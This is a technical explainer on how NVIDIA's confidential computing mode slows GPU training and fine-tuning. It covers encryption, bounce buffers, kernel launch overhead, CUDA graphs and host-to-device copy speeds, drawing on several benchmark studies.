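# The overhead of training and fine-tuning models on GPUs in confidential computing mode

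## What does confidential computing mode change about a training run?

Confidential computing mode (CC mode) is a setting on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from the H100 onward, that hides data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a neural network) from whoever operates the machine. Training sets the weights from scratch, while fine-tuning adjusts those of an existing model, usually with a smaller and more private dataset. Both consist mostly of arithmetic on GPUs, which CC mode barely slows. The extra time is spent moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, and passing values between GPUs.

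CC mode is for customers who own model weights or training data and rent machines they do not control. On an ordinary rented server, the provider runs the hypervisor, the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that a curious or compromised provider with hypervisor access can easily copy a tenant's weights and training data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records has legal reasons to prevent this, and a developer who places a proprietary model on someone else's hardware has commercial ones. Laws such as the GDPR and HIPAA require data protection without naming a technology, although NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that regulation in many cases requires confidential computing. CC mode costs the customer money largely because a slower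 run occupies the rented machines for longer.

### The trust boundary

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without detection. A confidential training run joins two of them. The first is a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The operating system, the NVIDIA driver and the training program run inside it. The second is a GPU in CC mode, which works only with that confidential VM. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports a scan of an H100's registers, done as an attacker on the host would do it. Turning CC mode on reduced the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94%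 to 0.02%.

The customer can check this pair by attestation before any secret enters it. The hardware produces a signed report of its identity and firmware, and the customer compares the report with known good values. The model's decryption keys go to the confidential VM only after this check, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no overhead to each training step.

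The two links that matter for speed are PCIe, which connects the CPU to the GPU, and NVLink, which connects GPUs directly to one another. CC mode treats data in storage and in transit as follows.

| Place | Treatment in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential VM | The CPU encrypts it |
| PCIe | The driver and the GPU encrypt data and commands |
| NVLink | Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic; the older Hopper GPUs do not |
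| GPU memory | Plaintext on Hopper; accounts of Blackwell differ |
| GPU cores | Plaintext |
| Disk and network | The customer's own software has to encrypt the data |

The protection of GPU memory rests on an assumption about what attackers can do. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, on a shared piece of silicon. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (2025), explain that the connections are so small that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tap them. Gu and colleagues add that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. In its introduction to CC mode on the H100, NVIDIA claims only that this memory is secure against "everyday physical attack tools". Very sophisticated physical attacks fall outside the threat model.

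Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory in CC mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 does, though no cloud provider offered that GPU in CC mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe weights as encrypted while in GPU memory. Verma and Drean (2026), who tested B300s themselves for *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, say GPU memory is not encrypted. The disagreement matters little for training time, since Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown of compute-bound work on B200s. They also found that CC mode reserves 700 MB of memory on each B200, which has 183 GB usable.

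Confidential computing mode does not stop an operator from cutting the power. Gu and colleagues also found that it leaves most of the metadata around the driver's control messages in plaintext, so an attacker can follow the messages' progress without reading their contents.

### Encryption and the bounce buffer

Traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU uses AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides a message and reveals tampering. To hide the message, the sender splits it into 16-byte blocks. It then runs a counter through the AES cipher with a secret key, which produces a stream of random-looking bits, and combines that stream with the data:

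C_i = P_i XOR AES(key, counter_i)

Here P_i is a block of the original data and C_i is the same block encrypted. No block depends on the one before it, so a processor can encrypt many at once.

To reveal tampering, the sender attaches an authentication tag, a short fingerprint of the encrypted message. The tag grows out of a running value X, which takes in one block at a time:

X_i = (X_(i−1) XOR C_i) × H

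H is a secret value derived from the key, and the multiplication follows special rules that keep the result at 16 bytes. Each X depends on the previous X, so in this form the values must be computed in order. Lee and colleagues argue that this chain stops a GPU from using its parallelism on AES-GCM. On CPUs, the tag seems to take less time than the rest of the work, since Yang and colleagues measured the tag function alone at a considerably higher speed than the full method.

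The receiver computes its own tag and reports an error if it differs from the sender's. Every message also uses a fresh starting value, called the initialization vector, so the same batch is encrypted differently each time it is sent. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends keep their own count of these values. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the check fails because the receiver's count has advanced. This scheme requires messages on each channel to stay in strict order.

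A GPU normally fetches data by reading the CPU's memory directly, but the CPU does not let any device read the private memory of a confidential VM. This restriction, rather than encryption itself, is why the driver routes data through a bounce buffer, a region of shared, unprotected host memory that both the VM and the GPU can access.

A batch of eight text sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, takes up 262,144 bytes if every token is stored as an eight-byte number. The training program assembles the batch in the private memory of the confidential VM. A CPU core encrypts it, computes the tag and puts the encrypted batch in the bounce buffer, where the operator can see it but cannot read it. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches it across PCIe, decrypts it, checks the tag and writes the plaintext into GPU memory. This is a host-to-device copy. A device-to-host copy follows the same route in reverse,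 with the GPU encrypting and the CPU decrypting.

A larger transfer is split into pieces. Asad and Grunseid traced about 8.25 GiB moving from a GPU to the CPU and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption routine, each for about 517 KB, which matched the size of the bounce buffer. CC mode cuts transfer speed so sharply mainly because the CPU does its share of the encryption in software, while the GPU has dedicated hardware for its share.

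Asad and Grunseid found that GPU copies went through bounce buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages itself. During their tests they also watched SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's general-purpose bounce buffer, and saw only disk and network traffic in it. Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB as an example of the buffer used for GPU copies, but the direct trace is better evidence, at least for the driver version Asad and Grunseid tested. The trace also implies that a batch read from the provider's disk passes through a bounce buffer twice, once on its way into the confidential VM and once on its way to the GPU.

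A newer standard, TDISP, lets a device exchange data directly with a confidential VM, without a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. Asad and Grunseid, writing in June 2026, did not yet have it on their machine.

### One training step

A training run repeats one short cycle, often millions of times. The CPU directs each cycle by sending commands. The most common is the kernel launch, which tells the GPU to run one function (a kernel), and Verma and Drean put the number of launches in a step at hundreds to thousands. In CC mode the commands and the kernels themselves cross PCIe in encrypted and signed form, so every launch costs extra however much arithmetic it starts. On a machine with several GPUs, each working on its own part of the data, the cycle runs like this:

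1. The CPU copies a batch to each GPU. The batch crosses PCIe through the bounce buffer.
2. In the forward pass, the GPU runs the batch through every layer of the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The weights and the intermediate results, or activations, stay in GPU memory. Only commands cross PCIe.
3. In the backward pass, the GPU works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that each weight needs. This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Again only commands cross PCIe.
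4. The GPUs exchange gradients, so that all of them make the same change. They use an all-reduce, an operation that sums values across GPUs and gives every GPU the result. The gradients cross NVLink, and on Blackwell each sender encrypts and each receiver decrypts.
5. The optimizer updates the weights. It usually relies on running averages from earlier steps, the optimizer state, which sits in GPU memory beside the weights. Commands cross PCIe, and nothing else does unless the customer has moved the optimizer state to CPU memory to save space.
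6. Now and then the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually the optimizer state from which it can resume after a failure. The checkpoint crosses PCIe through the bounce buffer and then leaves the confidential VM for a disk, so it also needs disk encryption.

Steps 3 and 4 overlap in practice. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, starts sending the gradients of some layers while the GPU is still computing those of others, so much of the communication happens during computation. Lee and colleagues describe every exchange between GPUs in this cycle as encrypted, which is true of Blackwell but not of Hopper, which sends NVLink traffic in plaintext.

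Many training programs also copy the loss from the GPU to the CPU to log it. Normally the CPU can request this copy and go on to queue more work for the GPU. In CC mode the request can block until the copy finishes, so the GPU may run out of work even though the copy is only a few bytes. Verma and Drean describe this stall in inference, the use of a finished model to generate text, where the CPU reads back every new token. A training script that reads the loss at every step makes the same kind of copy, though far less often.

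The overhead from this cycle depends on the model and batch size, so no single figure fits all training. A large model with a large batch keeps the GPU busy for a long time per command and per byte copied. A small model with a small batch needs much the same commands but does far less arithmetic, so the overhead takes up a larger share of its training time.

### Kinds of fine-tuning and parallelism

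Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is a small number such as 16. This reduces the number of trainable weights from dk to r(d + k). With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 weights, which is 0.8% of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would update.

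With LoRA, the gradients to exchange and the optimizer state shrink in proportion to the number of trained parameters. But the batch still passes forward through every layer, and the error still passes back through the fixed weights to reach the added matrices. A LoRA step therefore does less arithmetic than a step of full fine-tuning but needs much of the same kernel launching and coordination. Verma and Drean give this as the reason LoRA lost a larger share of its speed than full fine-tuning in their tests.

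Training on several GPUs requires some division of the work, and the choice decides what crosses NVLink and how often:

- Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. The GPUs exchange gradients at every step, and the whole model has to fit in the memory of each GPU.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs. No GPU can finish a layer alone, so they combine activations in every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass.
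- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, and tokens travel to the right GPU and back.
- Sharded parallelism divides the data as data parallelism does, but each GPU stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. The GPUs collect the full weights of a layer just before they need them and discard them afterwards, which saves memory and adds traffic.

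Large runs often combine several of these methods. Every exchange in the list is a collective, a communication operation involving several GPUs. A method with many small collectives is slowed most by any fixed delay per operation, while a method with a few large ones is slowed most by a loss of bandwidth.

### Two measures of overhead

Researchers report the slowdown in two ways that are easy to confuse. The step-time increase is the extra time per training step in CC mode, as a share of the time without it. The throughput loss is the share of training speed that CC mode takes away. If x is the throughput loss, then

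step-time increase = 1/(1 − x) − 1

If throughput falls by 30%, each training step takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as long. This is a 43% increase in step time, so a seven-day run takes ten days. The two percentages are close when the overhead is small (a 5% throughput loss is a 5.3% increase in step time), but the difference grows quickly with larger overheads (a 50% loss is a 100% increase). For those who pay for GPUs by the hour, the step-time increase is the more useful figure because the bill grows in the same proportion.

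Verma and Drean report throughput losses for training, while Asad and Grunseid report step times and their ratio, where 1.13× means that a step takes 13% longer. The figures must be converted to the same measure before they can be compared. Both pairs also switch the whole confidential stack on or off, so the overhead they measure includes encrypting CPU memory as well as running the GPU in CC mode.

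CC mode makes step times harder to measure. It disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. Asad and Grunseid also found that CUDA's usual timing function could return negative durations, so they used the ordinary clock or a timer register on the GPU instead. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption paths running but re-enables the counters, and Yang and colleagues used it to time individual operations. Asad and Grunseid warn that the debug mode they needed for detailed tracing slows the run, and they took their throughput figures from separate runs without it.

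## How much slower is training on one GPU, and why does batch size matter?

On one H100, small image networks took an average of 31% longer to train in CC mode with batches of 64 images, and about 7% longer with batches of 1,024. These figures come from Yang and colleagues' study, the most detailed so far of training on a single confidential GPU. Batch size matters because much of the extra time is a fixed amount per training step, and a larger batch spreads it over more images. Slower kernel launches are the most likely source of this fixed amount.

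### Six image networks on an H100

Yang and colleagues trained six convolutional image-recognition networks (VGG16, ResNet50, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet, Attention92 and Inception-v4) on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images (32 by 32 pixels). Each run made 200 passes through the data. They used an H100 NVL GPU with 94 GB of memory and a confidential VM based on Intel TDX. They compared this with the same training in an ordinary VM with CC mode off, so the overhead excludes any slowdown from virtualization itself.

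| Batch size | Average throughput loss | Largest throughput loss | Average increase in training time | Largest increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 24% | 36% | 31% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 7.3% | Not given | 6.7% | Not given |

The two measures agree well at batch size 64, where a 24% throughput loss converts to a 32% increase in time. They agree less well at batch size 1,024, where a 7.3% loss converts to a 7.9% increase but the reported increase is 6.7%. Averaging over several networks can only raise the 7.9%, so the reported time must include some time that the throughput figure leaves out. The gap is too small to change the overall conclusion.

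Yang and colleagues ran the GPU in the developer variant of CC mode. This variant should be about as fast as the full mode, but they give no full-mode results to confirm it. They also fixed the CPU at 2.1 GHz and turned off its automatic boost to get steadier timings. A slower CPU takes longer to issue commands, so this may have made the small-batch overhead larger than it would be with the CPU at full speed.

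The same study tested lower-precision arithmetic as a remedy. The runs above used FP32, which stores each number in four bytes. Automatic mixed precision (AMP) does some of the work in two-byte numbers and converts between the two formats. With batches of 64, AMP made the slowdown in CC mode worse. Training time rose by 50.9% on average and 92% at most, apparently compared with FP32 training without CC mode. The conversions add operations, and at this batch size the GPU does too little arithmetic for the faster format to make up for them.

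With batches of 1,024, AMP in CC mode cut training time by 7.8% on average, probably relative to FP32 without CC mode. Yang and colleagues give the baseline as AMP without CC mode, but that would mean CC mode made training faster, and their chart shows training times relative to FP32 without CC mode. Using two-byte numbers throughout (FP16) reduced training time further, by 27.7% on average. Switching from FP32 to FP16 can therefore more than offset the slowdown from CC mode, although the same switch would also speed up a run without CC mode.

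### Copying the images explains little of the slowdown

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of FP16 to the smaller amount of data copied from the CPU to the GPU. This is doubtful because the images are so small. A CIFAR-100 image in FP32 is 3 × 32 × 32 × 4 = 12,288 bytes, so a batch of 64 is 0.79 MB. At 3.03 GB/s, the highest copy speed they recorded in CC mode, copying the batch to the GPU takes 0.26 ms.

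The study does not report the time per step, but its throughput chart gives a minimum. The chart's scale ends at 14,000 images per second, so a batch of 64 took at least 64/14,000 of a second, or 4.6 ms. The copy therefore takes up at most 5.7% of a step. A network whose step time rose by the average 31% took at least 1.4 ms longer per step, and copying could explain less than a fifth of that. Small copies often run below the peak speed, but even at half that speed the copy would account for only a little over a third of the added time.

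The effect of batch size is stronger evidence against the copying explanation. Each image has the same number of bytes whatever the batch size, so copying takes about 4 microseconds per image at both batch 64 and batch 1,024. This constant time per image cannot explain why the overhead falls from 31% to 7% as the batch grows.

A rough calculation can separate the two kinds of cost. Suppose that the GPU processes images at the same rate for both batch sizes without CC mode. Let f be the fixed cost per step, as a share of step time at batch 64, and let p be the part that grows with the batch. The batch of 1,024 is 16 times larger, so

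f + p = 31%

f/16 + p = 6.7%

This gives f = 26% and p = 5%. If the GPU processes each image twice as fast with the larger batch, the fixed part rises to nearly 30%. Either way, most of the overhead at batch 64 comes from something that happens a set number of times per step. Copying could account for much of the small remainder, at least for the fastest networks.

By the same numbers, halving the copy with FP16 would save less than 3% of a step, far below the reported 27.7% reduction. Most of the gain must therefore come from faster arithmetic and less traffic within the GPU's own memory.

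### A model of where the time goes

To find the source of the overhead, Yang and colleagues divide a GPU program's running time into four parts. With simpler symbols than theirs, the model is

T = (1 − α) T_copy + Σ(L_i + W_i) + Σ(1 − β_i)(K_i + Q_i) + T_other

- T_copy is the time for copies between CPU and GPU, and α is the share of it that overlaps with other work.
- L_i is the time the CPU spends launching kernel i, and W_i is the wait before it can start that launch.
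- K_i is the time kernel i runs on the GPU, and Q_i is the time it waits in the GPU's queue before running.
- β_i is the share of kernel i's running and queueing time that overlaps with launches.
- T_other covers memory allocation and any remaining time the CPU spends waiting for the GPU.

Each overlap factor β_i ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means the kernel's full time is added to the total. When β_i is 1, the GPU finishes the kernel while the CPU is still busy with launches, so only the launch time is added.

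Yang and colleagues measured these parts in standard GPU benchmark programs, such as matrix calculations and clustering. The averages show which parts CC mode affects.

| Part of the running time | Average change in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Running a kernel (K) | 0.48% longer |
| Launching a kernel (L) | 1.42 times as long |
| Waiting to launch (W) | 1.43 times as long |
| Waiting in the GPU's queue (Q) | 2.32 times as long |
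| Copying data | 5.80 times as long |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 times as long |
| Freeing memory | 10.54 times as long |

The kernel figure confirms that arithmetic on the GPU does not slow down in CC mode, provided the program avoids unified memory. Unified memory moves data between CPU and GPU on demand, and it becomes far slower in CC mode. The table shows a high overhead for allocation, but this adds little time to a long training run because PyTorch keeps freed memory and reuses it in later steps.

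Launches take longer partly because of the confidential VM. The driver inside it needs the host for some operations, and each call to the host (a hypercall) requires a slow switch out of the VM. Yang and colleagues traced a single launch and found a chain of about 52 nested function calls in CC mode, compared with about 37 without it. The extra calls included ones to allocate a bounce buffer and convert private memory to shared memory. Asad and Grunseid instead stress the encrypted command channel to a control processor on the GPU. The two explanations are compatible, and in neither is encryption the main source of overhead. In Asad and Grunseid's test of text generation, the encryption library used only 0.5% of CPU time, and Verma and Drean also found that most of the launch overhead came from the set-up before encryption.

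The first launch of a kernel takes much longer than later ones. Yang and colleagues showed this with two artificial kernels that did nothing but sleep, launching each 100 times. The slow first launch also helps explain their worst case, a program with only ten launches, whose launch time rose by a factor of 5.31. A training run repeats the same kernels for thousands of steps, so the average time of later launches is a better guide to its overhead.

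Yang and colleagues did not count or time the launches in their image-training runs, so the link between launches and the 31% slowdown is a plausible inference. If a step contains 1,000 launches, an extra delay of only 1.4 microseconds per launch would add 1.4 ms to the step.

### When a long kernel hides a slow launch

The launch penalty is larger on newer GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured it on B200s, and Verma and Drean on B300s.

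| GPU | Launch without CC mode | Launch in CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 3.45 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds |
| B200 in an eight-GPU confidential group | Not given | About 31 microseconds |
| B300 | 7.4 microseconds | 26 microseconds |

Verma and Drean found that launches took about twice as long in CC mode on Hopper and 3.5 times as long on the B300. On Blackwell, but not on Hopper, the overhead also doubled when they moved from one GPU to several, and they could not explain why. Asad and Grunseid concluded that the overhead depends on the size of the confidential group the GPU belongs to. If so, a customer who trains on one GPU may get faster launches by renting it alone than by using one of eight GPUs in a shared confidential VM.

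A slow launch does not always delay training, since the CPU can issue the next launch while the GPU is still running the current kernel. Suppose a step consists of N equal kernels, each of which runs for K microseconds and takes L microseconds to launch. Apart from a short delay at the start, the step takes about

N × max(K, L)

If K is larger than L, launches queue up and the GPU always has work. If L is larger, the GPU sits idle after each kernel until the next one launches. This formula gives the following results for 1,000 kernels with the B200's single-GPU launch times.

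| Time per kernel | Step without CC mode | Step in CC mode | Step-time increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 5 ms | 15.7 ms | 214% |
| 10 microseconds | 10 ms | 15.7 ms | 57% |
| 20 microseconds | 20 ms | 20 ms | None |
| 100 microseconds | 100 ms | 100 ms | None |

A larger batch makes each kernel run longer without adding launches. Once a batch is big enough to occupy the whole GPU, increasing it 16 times makes most kernels run about 16 times longer. A kernel that took 10 microseconds then takes about 160, which is well above the launch time even in an eight-GPU group.

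In Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, some programs with long kernels took hardly any longer in CC mode, even though each launch was slower. A clustering program with 1,611 launches of short kernels was limited by launch time, so the slower launches made the whole program slower.

Real training steps mix long and short kernels. During a long matrix multiplication, the CPU can queue many launches ahead, which keeps the GPU busy through a series of short kernels afterwards. The queue empties whenever the CPU has to stop and wait for a result, which is one reason to avoid reading the loss at every step. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a call to copy 32 bytes to an H100 took 14.9 microseconds in CC mode, compared with 1.4 without it, and that copies from the GPU performed similarly.

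The relevant batch size is the number of examples the GPU processes at once. Many programs use gradient accumulation to reach a larger nominal batch size, adding up the gradients of several small batches before updating the weights. This launches the optimizer's kernels less often, but the forward and backward passes still launch all their kernels for every small batch. Accumulating gradients over sixteen batches of 64 therefore has nearly the same launch overhead as running sixteen separate training steps.

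A larger batch also reduces the number of weight updates. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 200 passes take about 156,000 updates at batch size 64 but fewer than 10,000 at 1,024. A customer may need to adjust the learning rate, and the resulting model may be better or worse. The fall in overhead from 31% to 7% means that each image is processed faster, but it doesn't show how many images the model needs to reach a given accuracy.

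Another way to lengthen kernels is fusion, which combines several small kernels into one, but Yang and colleagues warn against taking it to the extreme. When they held total kernel time constant and gradually reduced the number of launches, a single combined kernel was not the fastest, because its one launch was very slow.

### CUDA graphs

A CUDA graph avoids most launches without changing the kernels. The program records a sequence of launches once, and the CPU then replays it with one command. But each replay must run the same kernels with the same arguments and memory addresses, as PyTorch's *CUDAGraph Trees* (2023) explains.

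Asad and Grunseid tested the effect on a B200 with a small program that imitates one step of text generation. When the CPU issued the step's 181 launches one at a time (eager mode), CC mode raised the step time from 2.64 to 6.36 ms. When the whole step was in one graph, CC mode raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 ms, or 4%.

In eager mode, the step took 3.7 ms longer, which is more than the 2.2 ms expected from an extra 12 microseconds for each of 181 launches. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

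Recording only parts of a step helps less than recording all of it. The inference program vLLM normally splits its graph at every attention layer, which Asad and Grunseid estimate leaves about 185 commands per step. In their test with a 9-billion-parameter model, CC mode added 2.28 ms to a step that took 4.51 ms without CC mode. Training programs often cannot record a whole step, so they have the same problem.

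NVIDIA's *CUDA Graph*, a manual for its Megatron-LM training software, describes two main ways to record training steps as graphs. One records each layer, or selected parts of it, as a separate graph. The other records the forward and backward passes of an entire step as a single graph and leaves out the optimizer, which has its own optional graph. Both work for ordinary dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens sent to each expert changes from step to step, so the expert computation normally stays in eager mode. A feature still in development avoids this by fixing the sizes in advance.

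Other obstacles come from the training program itself. NVIDIA's *Handling Dynamic Patterns* lists four:

- decisions on the CPU that depend on values computed by the GPU
- data whose memory address changes between steps
- single numbers that change between steps, such as a learning rate
- inputs whose size changes between steps

Text examples vary in length, so fine-tuning often runs into the last of these. Padding every example to the same length solves the problem but makes the GPU process empty positions. For large runs, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B* calls recording a full step "extremely challenging in practice", partly because any of several software layers may contain an operation that a graph cannot record.

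NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs*, a guide to the related Megatron Bridge software, reports that graphs can make a training step anywhere from slightly slower to about 30% faster. They help most when the GPU is waiting for launches. In one test on H100s with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, steps averaged 42.0 seconds with graphs and 41.4 in eager mode. Graphs can also take up several extra gigabytes of GPU memory, which may force a smaller batch.

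Graphs are off by default in Megatron Bridge, and the guide advises against them for some common kinds of fine-tuning. One is full fine-tuning or LoRA with packed sequences, where the program joins several short examples into one long sequence. Megatron Bridge's per-layer graphs cannot accept the data marking where each example begins. The Megatron-LM manual describes a way to record the attention part of packed batches, but only with fixed maximum sizes. Megatron Bridge also cannot combine graphs with offloading to CPU memory.

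NVIDIA's figures do not come from comparing runs with CC mode on and off. Each kernel launch that a CUDA graph removes saves more time in CC mode, so graphs should speed up a run with many short kernels more with CC mode on than with it off. No published test appears to have measured this for training.

### Fine-tuning language models on one GPU

Most customers care more about language models than about small image networks, but there is hardly any public data on training language models on one confidential GPU. Verma and Drean's results for LoRA and full fine-tuning all come from eight-GPU machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) presents a confidential system for training, fine-tuning and inference, but its performance tests cover only inference, as do the CC benchmarks that NVIDIA published in 2026.

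Inference overhead also depends on the amount of work per command. With an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 62.8% at batch size 1 and 35.0% at batch size 64. Verma and Drean found a throughput loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200, but only 1% for a 70-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA also advises doing more work per launch.

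LoRA's slowdown can be roughly estimated for an 8-billion-parameter model that fits entirely on one B200, assuming 3,000 launches per step and an effective speed of 600 trillion operations per second. LoRA needs about four operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and two to carry the error back through the fixed weights. The assumed speed is probably too high for the small batch, which would use the GPU less efficiently.

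| Tokens per step | Arithmetic | Launches without CC mode | Launches in CC mode | Likely effect of CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27 ms | 10 ms | 47 ms | The step takes about 47 ms, or 73% longer |
| 32,768 | 1,748 ms | 10 ms | 47 ms | The arithmetic hides nearly all launches |

Even if the larger batch hid none of the additional launch time, the step would take only about 2% longer. This estimate counts only launches, not data loading, logging or any slowdown of the CPU. It suggests that the 31% overhead from small image networks is too high for a language model with long sequences and a well-filled GPU, but a LoRA run on short examples, one at a time, could exceed 31%.

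Tan and colleagues appear to have published the only single-GPU measurement of language-model fine-tuning in CC mode, and it covers a special case. They used LoRA to fine-tune two of Meta's OPT models on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. CC mode reduced throughput by 36.2% for the 30-billion-parameter model and by 14.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so each training step took 57% and 16% longer, respectively.

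Tan and colleagues chose the largest batch size so that the GPU would run out of memory. The training software then kept some weights in CPU memory and fetched them when needed, and they attribute the slowdown to this traffic. Their results therefore have little bearing on a LoRA run that fits on the GPU. They do limit the advice to use large batches, because a batch that pushes weights out of GPU memory replaces a small launch overhead with repeated copies through the bounce buffer.

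## How much does loading training data slow down?

In CC mode, copies from CPU memory to GPU memory run at 3 to 15 GB/s, compared with up to about 55 GB/s without it. This hardly slows down training a language model on text, because a million tokens take up only 8 MB. Training on images, graphs or recommendation data can slow down a lot if the model does little arithmetic for each byte it receives.

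### Measured copy speeds

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested an H200 and a B300 with the same programs, so their results are the easiest to compare across GPU generations. The table also includes results from four other groups. All speeds are for large host-to-device copies.

| GPU | Source | Without CC mode | In CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Yang and colleagues | Not given | 3.03 GB/s |
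| H100 | Tan and colleagues | 55.31 GB/s | 5.83 GB/s |
| H200 | Yin and Wang | 55.32 GB/s | 10.03 GB/s |
| B200, copy-size test | Asad and Grunseid | Not given | About 10 GB/s |
| B200, second figure | Asad and Grunseid | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | 55.48 GB/s | 11.26 GB/s |
| B300, pinned memory | Verma and Drean | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| B300, pageable memory | Verma and Drean | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

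The CPU is a more likely cause of the gap between 3 and 10 GB/s than the GPU generation, since the H100 and the H200 are both Hopper GPUs. Yang and colleagues found that one core of their Xeon, with its clock fixed at 2.1 GHz, ran AES-GCM at 3.36 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid measured 13.9 GB/s on one core of a newer Xeon. Copies to the GPU reached 90% of the core's speed on the first machine and 72% on the second. The clock alone probably doesn't account for the fourfold difference between the cores, and the two machines also ran different software. Someone who rents an H100 should therefore measure its copy speed rather than assume 3 GB/s.

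Speeds also vary on a single type of GPU. Asad and Grunseid give both 10 GB/s and 3.5 GB/s for the B200 without explaining the difference. Yin and Wang found a similar gap on another Blackwell GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, which reached more than 11 GB/s in one test and about 5 GB/s in another. The way a program makes its copies can apparently change the speed by a factor of two or three.

Small copies transfer data even more slowly. In Asad and Grunseid's test, copies of 64 KB ran at 1.86 GB/s, copies of 1 MB at 7.21 GB/s and copies of 64 MB at 9.64 GB/s. Below about 256 KB, the encryption's fixed set-up time of 3 to 6 microseconds affects the copy time more than the number of bytes does.

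These tests all start with data already in the confidential VM's memory, so they don't include the time it takes to read a dataset from disk and decrypt it.

### Why extra CPU threads do not help

A modern server has dozens of CPU cores, so sharing the encryption among them looks like an easy remedy. Asad and Grunseid tried this on a B200:

| CPU threads making copies | Total speed in CC mode |
|---|---|
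| 1 | 10.2 GB/s |
| 4 | 10.2 GB/s |
| 8 | 7.8 GB/s |
| 16 | 5.4 GB/s |

The driver runs its secure session with each GPU on a single thread, so only about one core encrypts data for each GPU at a time. During large copies, the encryption library kept that core 77% busy. On an eight-GPU machine, each GPU has its own session, so eight cores can encrypt in parallel.

Yin and Wang's tests suggest that the limit applies to each CUDA context rather than to each GPU. A context holds one program's memory and work on a GPU, and a training process normally has one context per GPU. A program can open several streams, or separate queues of work, within a context. On the RTX Pro 6000, adding streams left the speed at about 5 GB/s, but 24 contexts together reached about 35 GB/s. On the B300, several processes copying at once reached 34.18 GB/s in total. Asad and Grunseid's results are consistent with this,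 because their threads all shared one context.

Yin and Wang disagree with Asad and Grunseid about what limits copying speed. Yin and Wang attribute the limit to the secure copy channels, a scarce hardware resource that all copies in a context must share. As evidence, they switched off the CPU's special instructions for AES-GCM, and combined traffic in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. Switching off only the widest versions of those instructions reduced traffic by just 3.4%, so faster encryption would probably not have raised the 40.4 GB/s much. But one context cannot carry that much traffic, so the test probably used several. For an ordinary training process with one context, Asad and Grunseid's 77% is better evidence, and it suggests that encryption takes up the largest part of the copying time.

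### Pinned memory loses its advantage

PyTorch users often put batches in pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, so the GPU can read them directly. If a batch is in ordinary pageable memory, the driver must first copy it to a pinned area. Because of this extra copy, transfers from pageable memory reached only 19.2 GB/s on the B300 without CC mode, compared with 55.7 GB/s from pinned memory.

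In CC mode both kinds of data have to go through a bounce buffer, so pinning no longer saves a step.

Pinning may even add work, because NVIDIA's software handles pinned and ordinary memory differently. According to an NVIDIA reply in *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the main CUDA driver encrypts data from ordinary memory and places it in the bounce buffer, while the unified-memory driver does this for memory from CUDA's pinned allocation functions. Yang and colleagues saw signs of the latter on their H100, where NVIDIA's profiler labelled copies from pinned memory as "Managed", its term for unified memory.

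Three sources found no benefit from pinned memory in CC mode, but they disagree about how much the choice between pinned and pageable memory matters. Yang and colleagues found nearly the same speed for both on an H100. Verma and Drean found pageable memory clearly faster on a B300, at 15.0 GB/s compared with 4–11 GB/s for pinned memory. Their best guess is that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned route for CC mode. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential VMs on their B200 machine do not support pinned buffers at all, so they removed the requests for them.

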